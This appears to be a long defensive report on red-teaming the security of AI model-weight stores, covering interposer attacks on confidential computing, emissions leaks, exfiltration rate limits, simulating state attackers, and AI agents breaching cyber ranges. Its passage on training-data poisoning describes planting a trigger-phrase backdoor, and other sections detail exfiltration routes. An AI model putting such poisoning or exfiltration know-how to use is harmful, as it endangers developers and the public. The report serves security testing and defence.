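Testers can check several of the promised protections on a spare machine. They take full control of the operating system and try to read a marked file inside the protected area. They load altered software and confirm that attestation fails. They also examine the customer's side, because attestation is useless if the computer that holds the key sends the key without checking the attestation result.

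### Physical attacks for $1,000 or less

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the processors that confidential computing relies on. Each used an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Systems affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel's third-generation Xeon, with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | Extracted a secret key that the processor uses for attestation |
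| Battering RAM | The same generation | Under $50 | Read and changed protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Newer Intel and AMD processors, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys, and passed NVIDIA's attestation without any protection |

The costs for the first two come from eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe building their device from secondhand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

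WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled text. An observer who can't decrypt that text can still learn to recognize repeated values, and enough of them can reveal a key. Battering RAM instead sends the processor's requests to the wrong part of memory.

The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system. A disloyal data center administrator could have both. An outside hacker would have only control of the operating system, and a cleaner would have neither.

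The attacker may not have to enter the victim's building. Chuang and colleagues could use a key from one trusted machine to sign false attestations for any other. A thief could therefore buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to pass off another machine as properly protected. A company that sends its weights to any computer with a valid attestation would then send them to the thief.

The defense is to approve only particular processors in known locations, and some users of the technology have begun to do this. Testers can check it by having a genuine, properly working server that isn't on the approved list request the key to a dummy model. If the company's key server releases the key, the company is relying on attestation alone.

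### Why chipmakers exclude physical attacks

Intel said that attacks like WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of its memory encryption and that it didn't plan to list them as vulnerabilities. It said an optional feature on newer processors gives some additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel took the same position on the third attack in *TEE.fail* (2025), saying it was out of scope. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix for TEE.fail.

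This position has an engineering reason. An older Intel design for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some of that strength so that servers could protect up to a terabyte. The encryption is part of the hardware, and Intel told the TEE.fail team that a software update couldn't change it.

Chipmakers also assume that the data center's operator will guard the building. The Hacker News (2025) reported the resulting advice to run these servers in secure physical environments. This advice is reasonable for a company that trusts its operator and mainly fears hackers. But many customers use confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator, so they lack much of the protection they thought they had bought.

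Academic designs often make the same assumption. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses this hardware to prove facts about an AI model, excludes attackers who tap the memory or swap the GPU. RAND's SL4, however, calls for confidential computing that resists physical attack, and RAND noted in 2024 that the GPU versions did not provide this resistance. Thiergart and colleagues found the same gap in March 2026. An AI company therefore can't meet this part of SL4 just by buying the latest chips and turning on confidential computing.

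Until the hardware improves, protection against these attacks depends on doors, escorts and inspections. Larch's testers could extend the fake-technician test to a weight server by asking to replace its memory and trying to install a labeled dummy part. The control group would record whether anyone questioned the request, how long the tester was alone with the open server, and whether anyone inspected the server before it went back into use. A company that rents space should also run this test on the landlord's staff, with the landlord's written permission.

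### Listening for leaks through the wall

A computer's radio waves, sound and small changes in power use can reveal what it is doing. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. Governments use the name TEMPEST for this kind of spying and for the defenses against it.

Many experts think a thief couldn't steal a whole model this way, because the signals carry too little information. At one bit per second, a terabyte of weights would take more than 250,000 years to leak, while a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes. Shielding servers therefore mainly protects keys and passwords.

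In an emissions test, specialists run a known, repeating pattern on the equipment and try to detect it from outside the room with antennas and power-line sensors. This is stricter than a real attack because the testers know what to look for. Thiergart and colleagues require radio shielding and filtered power for rooms where people or machines handle protected models, and shielded racks for servers that hold the weights.

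A clean result applies only to the equipment and layout on the day of the test. A new cable through the wall or a damaged door seal could invalidate it, so the owner should repeat the test after building work. The testers may also lack a state's best receivers, in which case they can report the faintest signal they could have detected but can't rule out fainter ones.

### Looking for tampered hardware

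Someone may also alter equipment before it arrives or while it is in use. RAND's SL5 calls for frequent inspections, such as weekly, for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden devices. The SL5 draft adds X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests of critical hardware before use and periodically afterward. It also calls for companies to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware, produce valid attestations and keep the rest of the server out of protected memory.

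Sampling works well for a fault that affects a whole batch, but poorly for a few altered chips. Suppose Larch inspects 500 of its 50,000 chips, chosen at random:

| Altered chips in the delivery | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Larch would have to inspect about 13,000 chips to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of ten altered ones. These figures assume that inspectors recognize tampering when they see it. According to Thiergart and colleagues, a change made inside the chip during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. Such a change might well look normal on an X-ray.

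A careful spy would probably alter only a few chips and try to get them into the right servers. Larch should therefore inspect every part that goes into the weight store and a random sample of the rest. It should choose the sample after delivery, so that nobody at the supplier knows which boxes will be opened. Testers can measure the inspectors' skill by planting a few harmlessly altered parts, which the control group removes if the inspectors miss them.

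### How long a model takes to leave

The SL5 draft would put every system that needs direct access to the weights into a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside a single building. Only approved and signed software could run there. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave, so even a thief who defeated every other protection could only copy the weights out slowly.

The waiting time depends on the size of the model and the speed of the connection. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to send out at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days.

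A thief might not need the whole terabyte. RAND notes that models can still work well with their weights rounded to 4 bits each, and that even part of a model might be dangerous. It advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

| Speed of the connection | Full terabyte | One tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
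| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |
| 12.7 kilobits per second | 20 years | 2 years |

The last row shows RAND's suggestion for SL4, that no more than about 5% of the weights' size should be able to leave in a year. Larch's limit of one megabyte per second, which gave the defenders 23 days, is more than 300 times too high by that standard.

A limit that tight would allow about 1,600 characters of plain text per second, perhaps as much as 60 people can read. That might be enough for a small research team but not for a public chatbot. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The limits also do little to protect research secrets, which take up far less space than model weights.

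Training across several sites would be hindered most. Thiergart and colleagues don't allow a network connection between two enclaves, so larger transfers have to be made on encrypted drives. They suggest that distant sites might exchange updates this way once a day, but admit that such training may be infeasible.

### Testing every way out

A limit on how fast data can leave the cluster works only if it covers the combined traffic on every path out. If ten connections each allow 1 megabit per second, a thief who uses them all can take a terabyte in 9.3 days instead of 93. Testers therefore have to measure each path and then all of them together.

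Testers begin by listing everything that carries data out of the enclave, including model answers, logs, backups, temperature readings and the BMC network. They then send a harmless marked file along each path for ten minutes and measure how much arrives. At 1 megabit per second, no more than 75 megabytes should get through. The file should contain random data, which can't be compressed, because compression along the path would make it look faster than it is.

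The software inside the enclave needs testing too. RAND gives the example of a harmless-looking program that returns a single weight on request. Someone could run it repeatedly until they had the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues worry about combinations of approved programs that leak data only when run in a certain order. Testers should therefore try to rebuild a small dummy model using only approved software.

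Some paths exist only briefly and by accident. One of RAND's interviewees said that isolated classified networks had about 300 unintended communications a year with the outside. RAND doesn't report how long these connections lasted or how much data they carried. Even as one person's figure, this is worrying, because the people who run classified networks take isolation far more seriously than most companies do.

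If each of the 300 accidental connections lasted ten minutes, together they would be open for 50 hours a year, or about 0.6% of the time, so a single test at a random moment would almost certainly miss them. Yet at 1 gigabit per second, 14 of them could transfer a terabyte of data out. The SL5 draft requires exfiltration tests but lets each company decide how often to run them, so a company could comply by testing once a year.

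The automated and manual theft attempts that RAND recommends at SL4 work better together. In the automated test, software inside the protected area constantly tries to contact a computer on the internet, and any success reveals a gap. This is a good way to catch gaps that open briefly by accident, but the software tries only the routes its developers thought of. In the manual test, a team starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for more creative ways to get data out, such as hiding it in a stream of error messages.

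Someone could also steal data on the encrypted drives used for large transfers between enclaves, and no network test covers these drives. One drive can hold a whole model and fit in a coat pocket. Testers should try to leave with a marked drive, and compare the number of drives that left one enclave with the number that reached the next.

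## Can a test team imitate the most capable state attackers?

No team a company can hire matches a top-priority state operation, which RAND calls OC5. But a company can give its testers much of what a state would obtain, such as an employee's account or control of a server, and see whether the remaining defenses hold. Some of a state's most effective methods have no safe substitute, so the defenses could still fail against a state even if a test finds nothing.

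### Two thousand person-years

Five testers working for 12 weeks, the shortest attack that DORA allows, supply about 1.2 person-years. RAND's attacker levels are far larger:

| Operation | People | Time | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small red team | 5 | 12 weeks | 1.2 |
| Larch's testers (invented) | 7 | 14 weeks | 1.9 |
| OC3 | 10 | Six months (RAND's wording is "several months") | 5 |
| OC4 | 100 | One year | 100 |
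| OC5 | 1,000 | Two years (RAND's wording is "years") | 2,000 |

On these assumptions, the state has about 1,700 times as much labor as the five testers. That ratio exaggerates the gap in one way, because the state uses part of its labor to obtain things that a company can give its testers, such as a password or a network diagram.

It also leaves out everything the state did before the operation began. The definition of OC5, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also use, includes infrastructure and access built up over decades, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND warns against judging an attack by what it would cost from scratch. A web browser flaw might cost an estimated $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one pays very little to use it again.

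The largest AI companies could probably afford an OC5 budget of up to $1 billion, which is about what Larch's 50,000 chips cost for nine months at $3 an hour each. But no company can hire 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything public, or get legal permission to tap a telephone network.

### Giving testers what a state would obtain

For Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, the answer is to change where the testers start. They drew on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society. They write that companies can generally buy tests against OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, often at a high price, but that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. For a test at that level, they would give the red team:

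- insider credentials, such as a researcher's account, to represent an employee who works for the state
- simulated zero-days, meaning the control of a server that an unknown flaw would have provided
- physical access to the site, as if the team had already deceived or bribed someone at the gate
- full knowledge of the system, to replace years of study

The plan for a data center test would include this kind of help from the start. In a bank test, the control group usually gives it only when the testers get stuck.

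If Larch's control group chooses which server to give the testers, it could pick an unimportant one and still claim to have simulated a zero-day. The testers should choose the server themselves, or the control group should draw it at random from all those that accept outside connections.

Gekker and colleagues found no standard for elite red-teaming that applies across organizations. They expect that if guidance is vague, some companies will hire too few people, forbid realistic attacks and still claim to comply. They therefore want a written specification of how many person-years of elite expertise and how much money a test needs. It would also list aggressive tactics that a company should allow, including malware, deception of staff, physical entry, and real or simulated human intelligence operations. However, companies may refuse to use rules that are too rigid.

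They also want contracts that reward testers for finding serious flaws. A security firm that earns a flat fee and hopes for repeat business has little reason to report flaws that would embarrass its client.

Three of the paper's 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments to AI companies and governments. Two of them founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. Independent peer reviewers received that disclosure before they began, and RAND required them to consider whether the methods could have favored Irregular and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

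This was a serious attempt to deal with the conflict, but reviewers couldn't know how the experts would have answered questions written by someone else. The results don't look promotional, because the experts' scores put red-team specifications outside the top ten for importance, though second for cost-effectiveness, a measure that also accounts for effort and neglect.

### What RAND asks for at each level

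RAND's 2024 security levels already include some of this access. Each level adds to the requirements of the one below:

| Level | Who tests | What they do or receive | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The company's own security staff | Look for flaws at least once a year | No requirement |
| SL2 | An accredited outside organization | Reviews and attacks the system before the company considers it secure | No requirement |
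| SL3 | An elite outside team, alongside continuous testing by the company | Receives designs, code, employee credentials and any other access that would let it test another part of the system | 2 |
| SL4 | An outside team with a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services | Attacks the physical protection of the weight store as well as its network defenses | 4 |
| SL5 | A permanent group of top specialists | Searches for zero-days in systems that matter to the weights | 8 |

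At SL5, RAND asks only for the search for zero-days, not for a larger red team. A company could therefore meet every testing requirement on this list without anyone trying to imitate an OC5 operation.

The last column may do more to make up for that than the search does. RAND counts a layer as independent only if the company believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. Testers examine each layer separately, so they don't need the skill to get past seven layers before they can attack the eighth. If they defeat any one layer, RAND counts the whole system as having failed.

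If each of eight layers of defense had an even chance of stopping a state attacker, and they failed independently, all eight would fail in only one attempt out of 256. But one administrator might have the passwords for three of them. Testers should therefore attack each layer and also look for people, suppliers and software that several layers share.

For research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply a similar idea to people. At their level 4, the company divides sensitive research into compartments and runs a separate red-team exercise on each. A tester could start with a researcher's account in one compartment and try to read files in another. That would test the company's claim that a planted spy could steal only one project's secrets.

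### What a head start can reveal

Suppose a thief has to get an employee's account, use it to reach the weight store, and then copy the weights out. The thief's chance of success is the chance of getting the account multiplied by the chance of completing the other steps once they have it.

If testers who start with an account succeed in 2 of 10 attempts, an attacker who has an account has roughly a 20% chance of success. A state with a 90% chance of getting an account would then succeed about 18% of the time, and one certain to get an account would succeed 20% of the time. The owner can therefore plan for 20% without knowing how good any state is at stealing accounts.

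A state would probably do much better than the testers after getting the account. The 20% figure assumes that it would do no better and is therefore closer to a minimum. The owner should worry even if the testers fail every time.

A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one. If five people can reach the model weights from an ordinary account in 12 weeks, a state with the same account almost certainly can too. A company's claim to SL5 protection is false if such a team steals its dummy weights.

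### Taking the access away again

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) is more concerned with tampering than with theft. An attacker might make a model less capable, or train it to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The paper divides the test in two because few people can both break into a network as a state would and corrupt a model during training. Teams from US intelligence agencies would attack the infrastructure, and private security firms would attack the model, starting from various assumed levels of access.

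The private firms would work on an isolated copy of the training system, since corrupting a real run could waste millions of dollars. In the first rounds they would have full access, knowledge of the defenses and extra time. Later rounds would remove these advantages step by step. At Larch, the results might look like this:

| Round | What the attackers start with | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
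| 1 | The ability to edit any training data, and knowledge of how the data filters work | They plant the hidden behavior and nobody notices |
| 2 | The ability to edit any training data, but no knowledge of the filters | They plant it again and nobody notices |
| 3 | Only the ordinary tool for uploading data | The filters catch the poisoned data |

Larch has learned how much access its defenses can withstand. Hiding the details of the filters didn't help, but preventing direct edits to the data did, so the company should spend its money on controlling who can edit the data directly. The rounds don't show how likely an attacker is to get that access, so Larch has to find that out from the attack on the infrastructure.

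Testers can't forget what they learned in round 1, so Larch would need new attackers for rounds 2 and 3. Otherwise, the attackers would only be pretending not to have that knowledge. The defenders also learn from each round, so an improvement between rounds may come from practice.

Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure that attacks on a copy are realistic enough. They also don't know how to test poisoning in the earliest stage of training, because later training may erase its effects. If the poison survived and the company couldn't remove it, the company might have to start the run again.

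Some attackers could tamper with a model without entering the system, because developers train models on public text that anyone can write. Banerjee and Aarne cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant hidden behavior in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A test of the building and network would not cover this attack.

They propose the graduated rounds only for attacks on models, but an owner could test its defenses against weight theft in the same way. The testers could start from a server next to the weight store, then from a researcher's account, and finally from outside the network. The owner would see which barrier stopped them.

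### Methods with no safe substitute

A test team can't use some state attackers' methods because they are illegal, too slow or unknown to the team. A company can let the team start from the likely result of each method, but it can't test whether the method would work.

| State method | What the company can give testers | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit or threaten an employee | The employee's account, badge and laptop | Whether the employee would refuse or report the approach |
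| Get an agent hired | A new employee's access | Whether vetting would have found the agent |
| Alter equipment before delivery | A harmless altered part to hide in a shipment | Whether inspectors would recognize a state's best work |
| Wait for years | Old passwords, documents and a foothold | Whether the defenders would have noticed during those years |
| Use an unknown technique | The access it might provide | Whether it would reach something that the company thinks nobody can reach |

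The human methods are probably the largest omission. RAND's experts estimated that each of the five methods, including bribery and extortion, would have a better than 80% chance of success in an OC5 operation. For getting an agent hired, they estimated at most 20% for OC3 and between 40% and 60% for OC4. These estimates assume SL1 defenses, so a better-protected company should do better. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about research secrets ranked human intelligence as the most important kind of threat.

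A company can test part of how its employees respond to attackers without offering anyone a bribe. RAND suggests that security staff imitate attackers and see whether employees report them. For example, a tester could pose as a consultant who offers a researcher a generous fee for a vague "expert call". RAND also cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of stealing information, which found that in almost 40% of cases other people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. A company can check whether its staff know where to report such behavior and whether anyone follows up on the reports.

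States can also combine these methods. RAND cites reports that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program involved both a Dutch mole and hacked suppliers. A test that gives an insider's account to one team and an altered part to another would miss what an attacker could do with both.

Patience gives a state an advantage, but a longer intrusion also gives defenders more chances to notice it. Suppose defenders have a 2% chance of noticing an intruder in any week. They would catch 22% of intruders within 12 weeks and 88% within two years, so a short test could make them look worse than they are. But an intruder can stay inactive for months, and RAND reports that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. The weekly chance at many organizations must therefore be far below 2%.

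Unknown techniques are the hardest to plan for. RAND gives examples of states that developed new kinds of attack years or even decades before anyone else discovered them. Giving the test team the access such an attack would provide helps only if the company guesses correctly what that access would be. For example, a company won't ask the team to simulate a flaw in a device that everyone believes is too simple to have one.

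A company can rely less on guesses about attackers by building systems with fewer places to attack. RAND's 2026 design for data centers that only run finished models uses minimal features, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a component behaves as specified. A proof can cover every possible input, while testers can only try some. But it applies only to what the specification describes, so a proof about a one-way link doesn't cover someone carrying a drive out of the data center.

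### Should government hackers run the tests?

Intelligence agencies have some of the skills and knowledge that companies can't buy. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" tests of strategically important AI systems, led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. The agencies would use zero-days, physical intrusion, deception and insider credentials, along with advanced state techniques that Nevo thinks commercial testers can't replicate. Companies would have to fix critical flaws quickly.

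Gekker and colleagues also think that government-run tests can be better than commercial ones, because agencies have concrete intelligence about attackers. Nevo led RAND's 2024 study of model weights and is a senior author of their paper, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation. Banerjee and Aarne cite Eligible Receiver 97 as a precedent, but the NSA's testers used only public tools in that exercise, so it provides little evidence of what they could achieve with secret ones.

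An agency might still hold back its best tools in a test, even though they would make the test more realistic. RAND notes that using a zero-day risks exposing it. If an agency used one against an AI company, alert defenders could find it and report it to the software's maker, and the agency could no longer use it to spy on other countries. A company should ask the agency to say, at least in general terms, what it left out.

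The tests would also take scarce specialists away from other work. If each quarterly test needed 20 of them for ten weeks, testing five companies would occupy about 77 people full time. Each company would get about 15 person-years of testing a year, much more than Larch's two but far less than 2,000.

Secrecy would make the results harder to use. Banerjee and Aarne want them classified so that attackers can't use them as a guide, with anonymous lessons shared among the companies. But an engineer without a security clearance might not be allowed to read about the flaw they have to fix. Customers and the public would have to trust a government's summary, or might see nothing.

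A central file on the weaknesses of every leading AI company would also be very valuable to a foreign spy. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. The risk would be smaller if each company kept its own full report and the agency kept only what it needed for the next test.

Finally, a company with foreign customers would have to explain why American intelligence officers had been inside its network, and the customers might reasonably suspect that the officers had looked around or left something behind. US law also bars the CIA from domestic police and internal security work, so lawyers would have to settle its role before the test. The rules of engagement should exclude customer data, and the company's control group should record everything and be able to stop the test.

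Banerjee and Aarne would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in the second year. By the third year, the tests could become compulsory for developers that have large federal contracts or that the government considers critical infrastructure. A small pilot is sensible because it would show whether companies actually learn more from the agencies than from the best private testers. If they don't, the secrecy and the loss of trust would be hard to justify.

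### What a clean result proves

Suppose n attempts to steal a dummy model all fail. If the attempts were independent and each had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of n failures would be (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often use the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as a 95% upper bound on the success rate. A higher success rate would make n failures even less likely.

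| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single clean test therefore rules out very little. Even after six clean tests, an attacker might succeed more than one time in three. With Nevo's quarterly tests, a company would take seven and a half years to complete 30 and almost 75 years to complete 299. By then it would have replaced its chips, software and many of its staff several times.

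A state can also try again. If each attempt had a 9.5% chance of success, ten independent attempts would give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

These bounds assume that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true in real tests. The same firm may use the same methods every time, against defenders who have learned to recognize them, so thirty attempts by one team may provide little more evidence than one. The federal agency that CISA tested was used to catching its own red team but missed CISA's.

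The bounds also assume that the tests are comparable to the real attack. Suppose one site in three has a flaw that only an intelligence agency knows how to exploit. Commercial testers can't use the flaw, so they are no more likely to succeed at the sites that have it. Thirty clean tests would leave the chance that a particular site has the flaw at one in three. The formula would still give an upper bound of 9.5%, which would badly mislead the owner.

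Repeated tests are more useful for narrow questions. For example, Larch can try 59 times to take a tagged drive out of the building, on different shifts and with different people. If the guards stop every attempt, Larch has good evidence that they would stop at least 95% of similar attempts, but it can't conclude the same about attempts by a spy who has befriended a guard.

### False confidence, or the best check available?

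Critics of these tests worry that a clean report will reassure people more than it should. Gekker and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security" when companies give testers too few resources, restrict their attacks and don't have to fix what they find. An executive may remember that the red team failed but forget that it had only five people and couldn't enter the building. The danger is greater if a regulator or an insurer accepts the report as proof of SL5. Some of RAND's experts think no system can seriously hinder an OC5 operation, and if they are right, any report that a system meets SL5 is wrong.

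Supporters reply that the alternative is usually paperwork. Y-12's high ratings before the 2012 break-in rested largely on contractors' self-assessments. Even a weak red team can find a broken camera or a forgotten account that still works, and a state attacker could use either.

CISA's 2022 test of a large infrastructure operator supports both sides. Earlier penetration tests may have made the operator's managers too confident, but they needed another test to see how vulnerable they still were.

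Nobody has good evidence on how well a clean red-team result predicts security at an AI company. Gekker and colleagues call for research into whether different assessors reach the same conclusions, and whether organizations that score well later have fewer incidents. Both questions are easier to answer for ordinary crime than for state espionage, because a company may never learn that a state has stolen from it.

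Companies should keep testing and giving testers generous access, because a state could also use any route the testers find. But the critics are right about what a clean test can't prove, so companies should describe tests accurately and not call a site "tested to SL5". Larch's report could instead say that seven people with a researcher's account and 14 weeks copied a quarter of a dummy model before an analyst stopped them, and that nobody tried bribery, factory-altered chips or a real zero-day.

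## How do AI agents change these tests?

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal with software tools and chooses each step itself. In 2026 agents became good enough at breaking into networks to do part of a red team's work for a few hundred dollars. This makes tests cheaper, but attackers can use agents too, which increases the threat.

### What Mythos did to classified systems

On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. His source was General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. The Economist quoted him, and social media users presented the quote as NSA confirmation of a breach, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually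 happened*.

Warner said Mythos had broken in, but an unnamed US official later told the Associated Press only that it had found vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran the tests together through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Mythos. The model identified certain flaws within hours, but the official said this didn't mean it could exploit them that quickly.

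The public accounts also differ on what was tested. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) describes agencies running Mythos against their own classified environments. *When AI Becomes the Red Team*, by the security vendor Kiteworks, describes a test on a replica of the NSA's systems, with engineers present and other security tools in use. Kiteworks calls this version a "more credible reconstruction" but names no official who confirmed it.

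Kiteworks attributes its claim about a replica to a clarification by Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article. But the post that Straight Arrow quotes doesn't mention a replica. Joshi wrote that the result "surely" depended on other tools and very particular conditions, which sounds like an inference.

The difference matters because a replica may lack the forgotten accounts and careless settings that CISA's testers kept finding on live networks. The NSA declined to comment, and nobody has published the number of flaws, the share that were false alarms or how much the engineers helped. The exercise is fair evidence that Mythos can speed up the search for flaws in well-guarded systems, but poor evidence that it could break into them alone.

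### A hardened network for $168

Much better evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for practice attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range.

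| Range | Model | Complete successes | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: company network, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Cooling Tower: industrial controls, 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy: hardened company network, no planned route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No success |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
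| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The first two rows come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated technical problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate Windows domains for office work, administration and research, encrypts or signs internal traffic, and runs software that monitors for malware. AISI gave the agents a computer connected to the network, but no passwords, and told them to gain administrative control of the research domain, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

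AISI spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had not planted a way in, so an agent's progress can't be measured by counting steps from a list. The agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

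GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably at least 78%, calculated by the same method as the bounds for clean tests. The estimate applies only to this network, because all 12 runs attacked it.

Several conditions also made the attack easier. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and so was a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. The software lacked the latest patches. A misconfigured router let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, so AISI had accidentally run an assumed-breach test.

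SpecterOps, which helped AISI build the range, also tests OpenAI's infrastructure and has worked on training material for OpenAI's models. There is no public sign that the Astra models had seen anything like Zero Energy in training. Results from other companies' models would help to rule that out, and AISI expects to test some of those models.

### Would defenders have caught them?

Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to alerts. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result therefore doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

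Other tests suggest that agents have improved more at breaking in than at hiding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in all the simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored only 52% on tests of evasion, against 51% for the older model. Irregular sells security testing to AI companies, but that gives it no obvious reason to report little progress in evasion.

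The lack of defenders in Zero Energy is less artificial than it might seem, though. An agent that sets off alarms will still succeed if nobody acts on the important ones, and three of the organizations CISA tested sometimes failed to act on them. An agent's speed also leaves defenders less time to respond. Larch's analyst took six days to notice the testers' file transfer, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically finished its whole attack in less than a day.

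An AI company can measure this by running an agent against a copy of its network while its own analysts work a normal shift. The useful figure is how much more time the agent needed to finish when someone stopped it. Defenders keep an advantage at the weight store because agents can't speed up a slow connection. Larch's dummy file would still take 23 days to copy out, however quickly an agent reached it. Research secrets are much smaller, so a slow connection doesn't protect them.

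### Hundreds of attacks instead of one

Bank-style tests happen every few years because they need skilled people for months. A company can run an agent after every large change to its network and repeat the attack from many starting points, such as a researcher's account, a supplier's laptop or each internet-facing server.

Quarterly tests would take decades to reach the 299 failed attempts needed to put a 1% upper bound on an attacker's success rate. With the budget of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, 299 attempts would cost about $50,000 and take 19 days on ten copies of the network. But the bound would be misleading, because runs of one model share blind spots. Larch would learn more from 50 runs of each of six models, and more still if some of the attackers were people.

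An agent's success also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness then closed the gap. A report on an agent's attack should therefore name the harness and the budget as well as the model, since an attack could fail because a weak harness stopped after an hour.

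It should also describe the target, since evaluators use "hardened" in different ways. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened, but GPT-6 Astra beat it every time. Irregular found that the same model could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets.

Agents can also search more software for unknown flaws than any human team could read. According to The Next Web, Mythos found thousands of them in operating systems and browsers, including one that had been in OpenBSD, which is known for its security, for 27 years. In an AI data center, the obvious places to look are the job scheduler and the firmware of the baseboard management controllers. Agents also make the zero-day search that RAND requires at SL5 far less expensive.

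### More flaws than anyone can safely fix

Every flaw an agent finds needs a repair, and repairs can cause outages. In November 2026 the NSA's classified network failed intermittently. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked the failures to patching of PHP, a common language for websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*). It is not known whether AI found the PHP flaw. Two unnamed people said that most of the outages in a wider series that month appeared to come from efforts to patch quickly with AI (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *DNI Clayton*).

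The NCSC now advises organizations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. A cluster's owner can patch a web server that quickly, but would be unwise to rush a patch to the software that schedules 50,000 chips, because a bad one could halt every job. Larch could test each fix under load on one rack first. If agents report 400 flaws in a week, its engineers will also have to decide which ones could help an attacker reach the model weights. An agent can help by trying to reach the weight store from each flaw.

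### A stronger ordinary attacker

Because these attacks are cheap, companies should change what they assume about criminals. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He advised organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That includes RAND's 2024 estimates of what each grade of attacker can do. A small gang at OC2 or OC3 may now be able to attempt network attacks that RAND's experts thought feasible only for better-funded groups.

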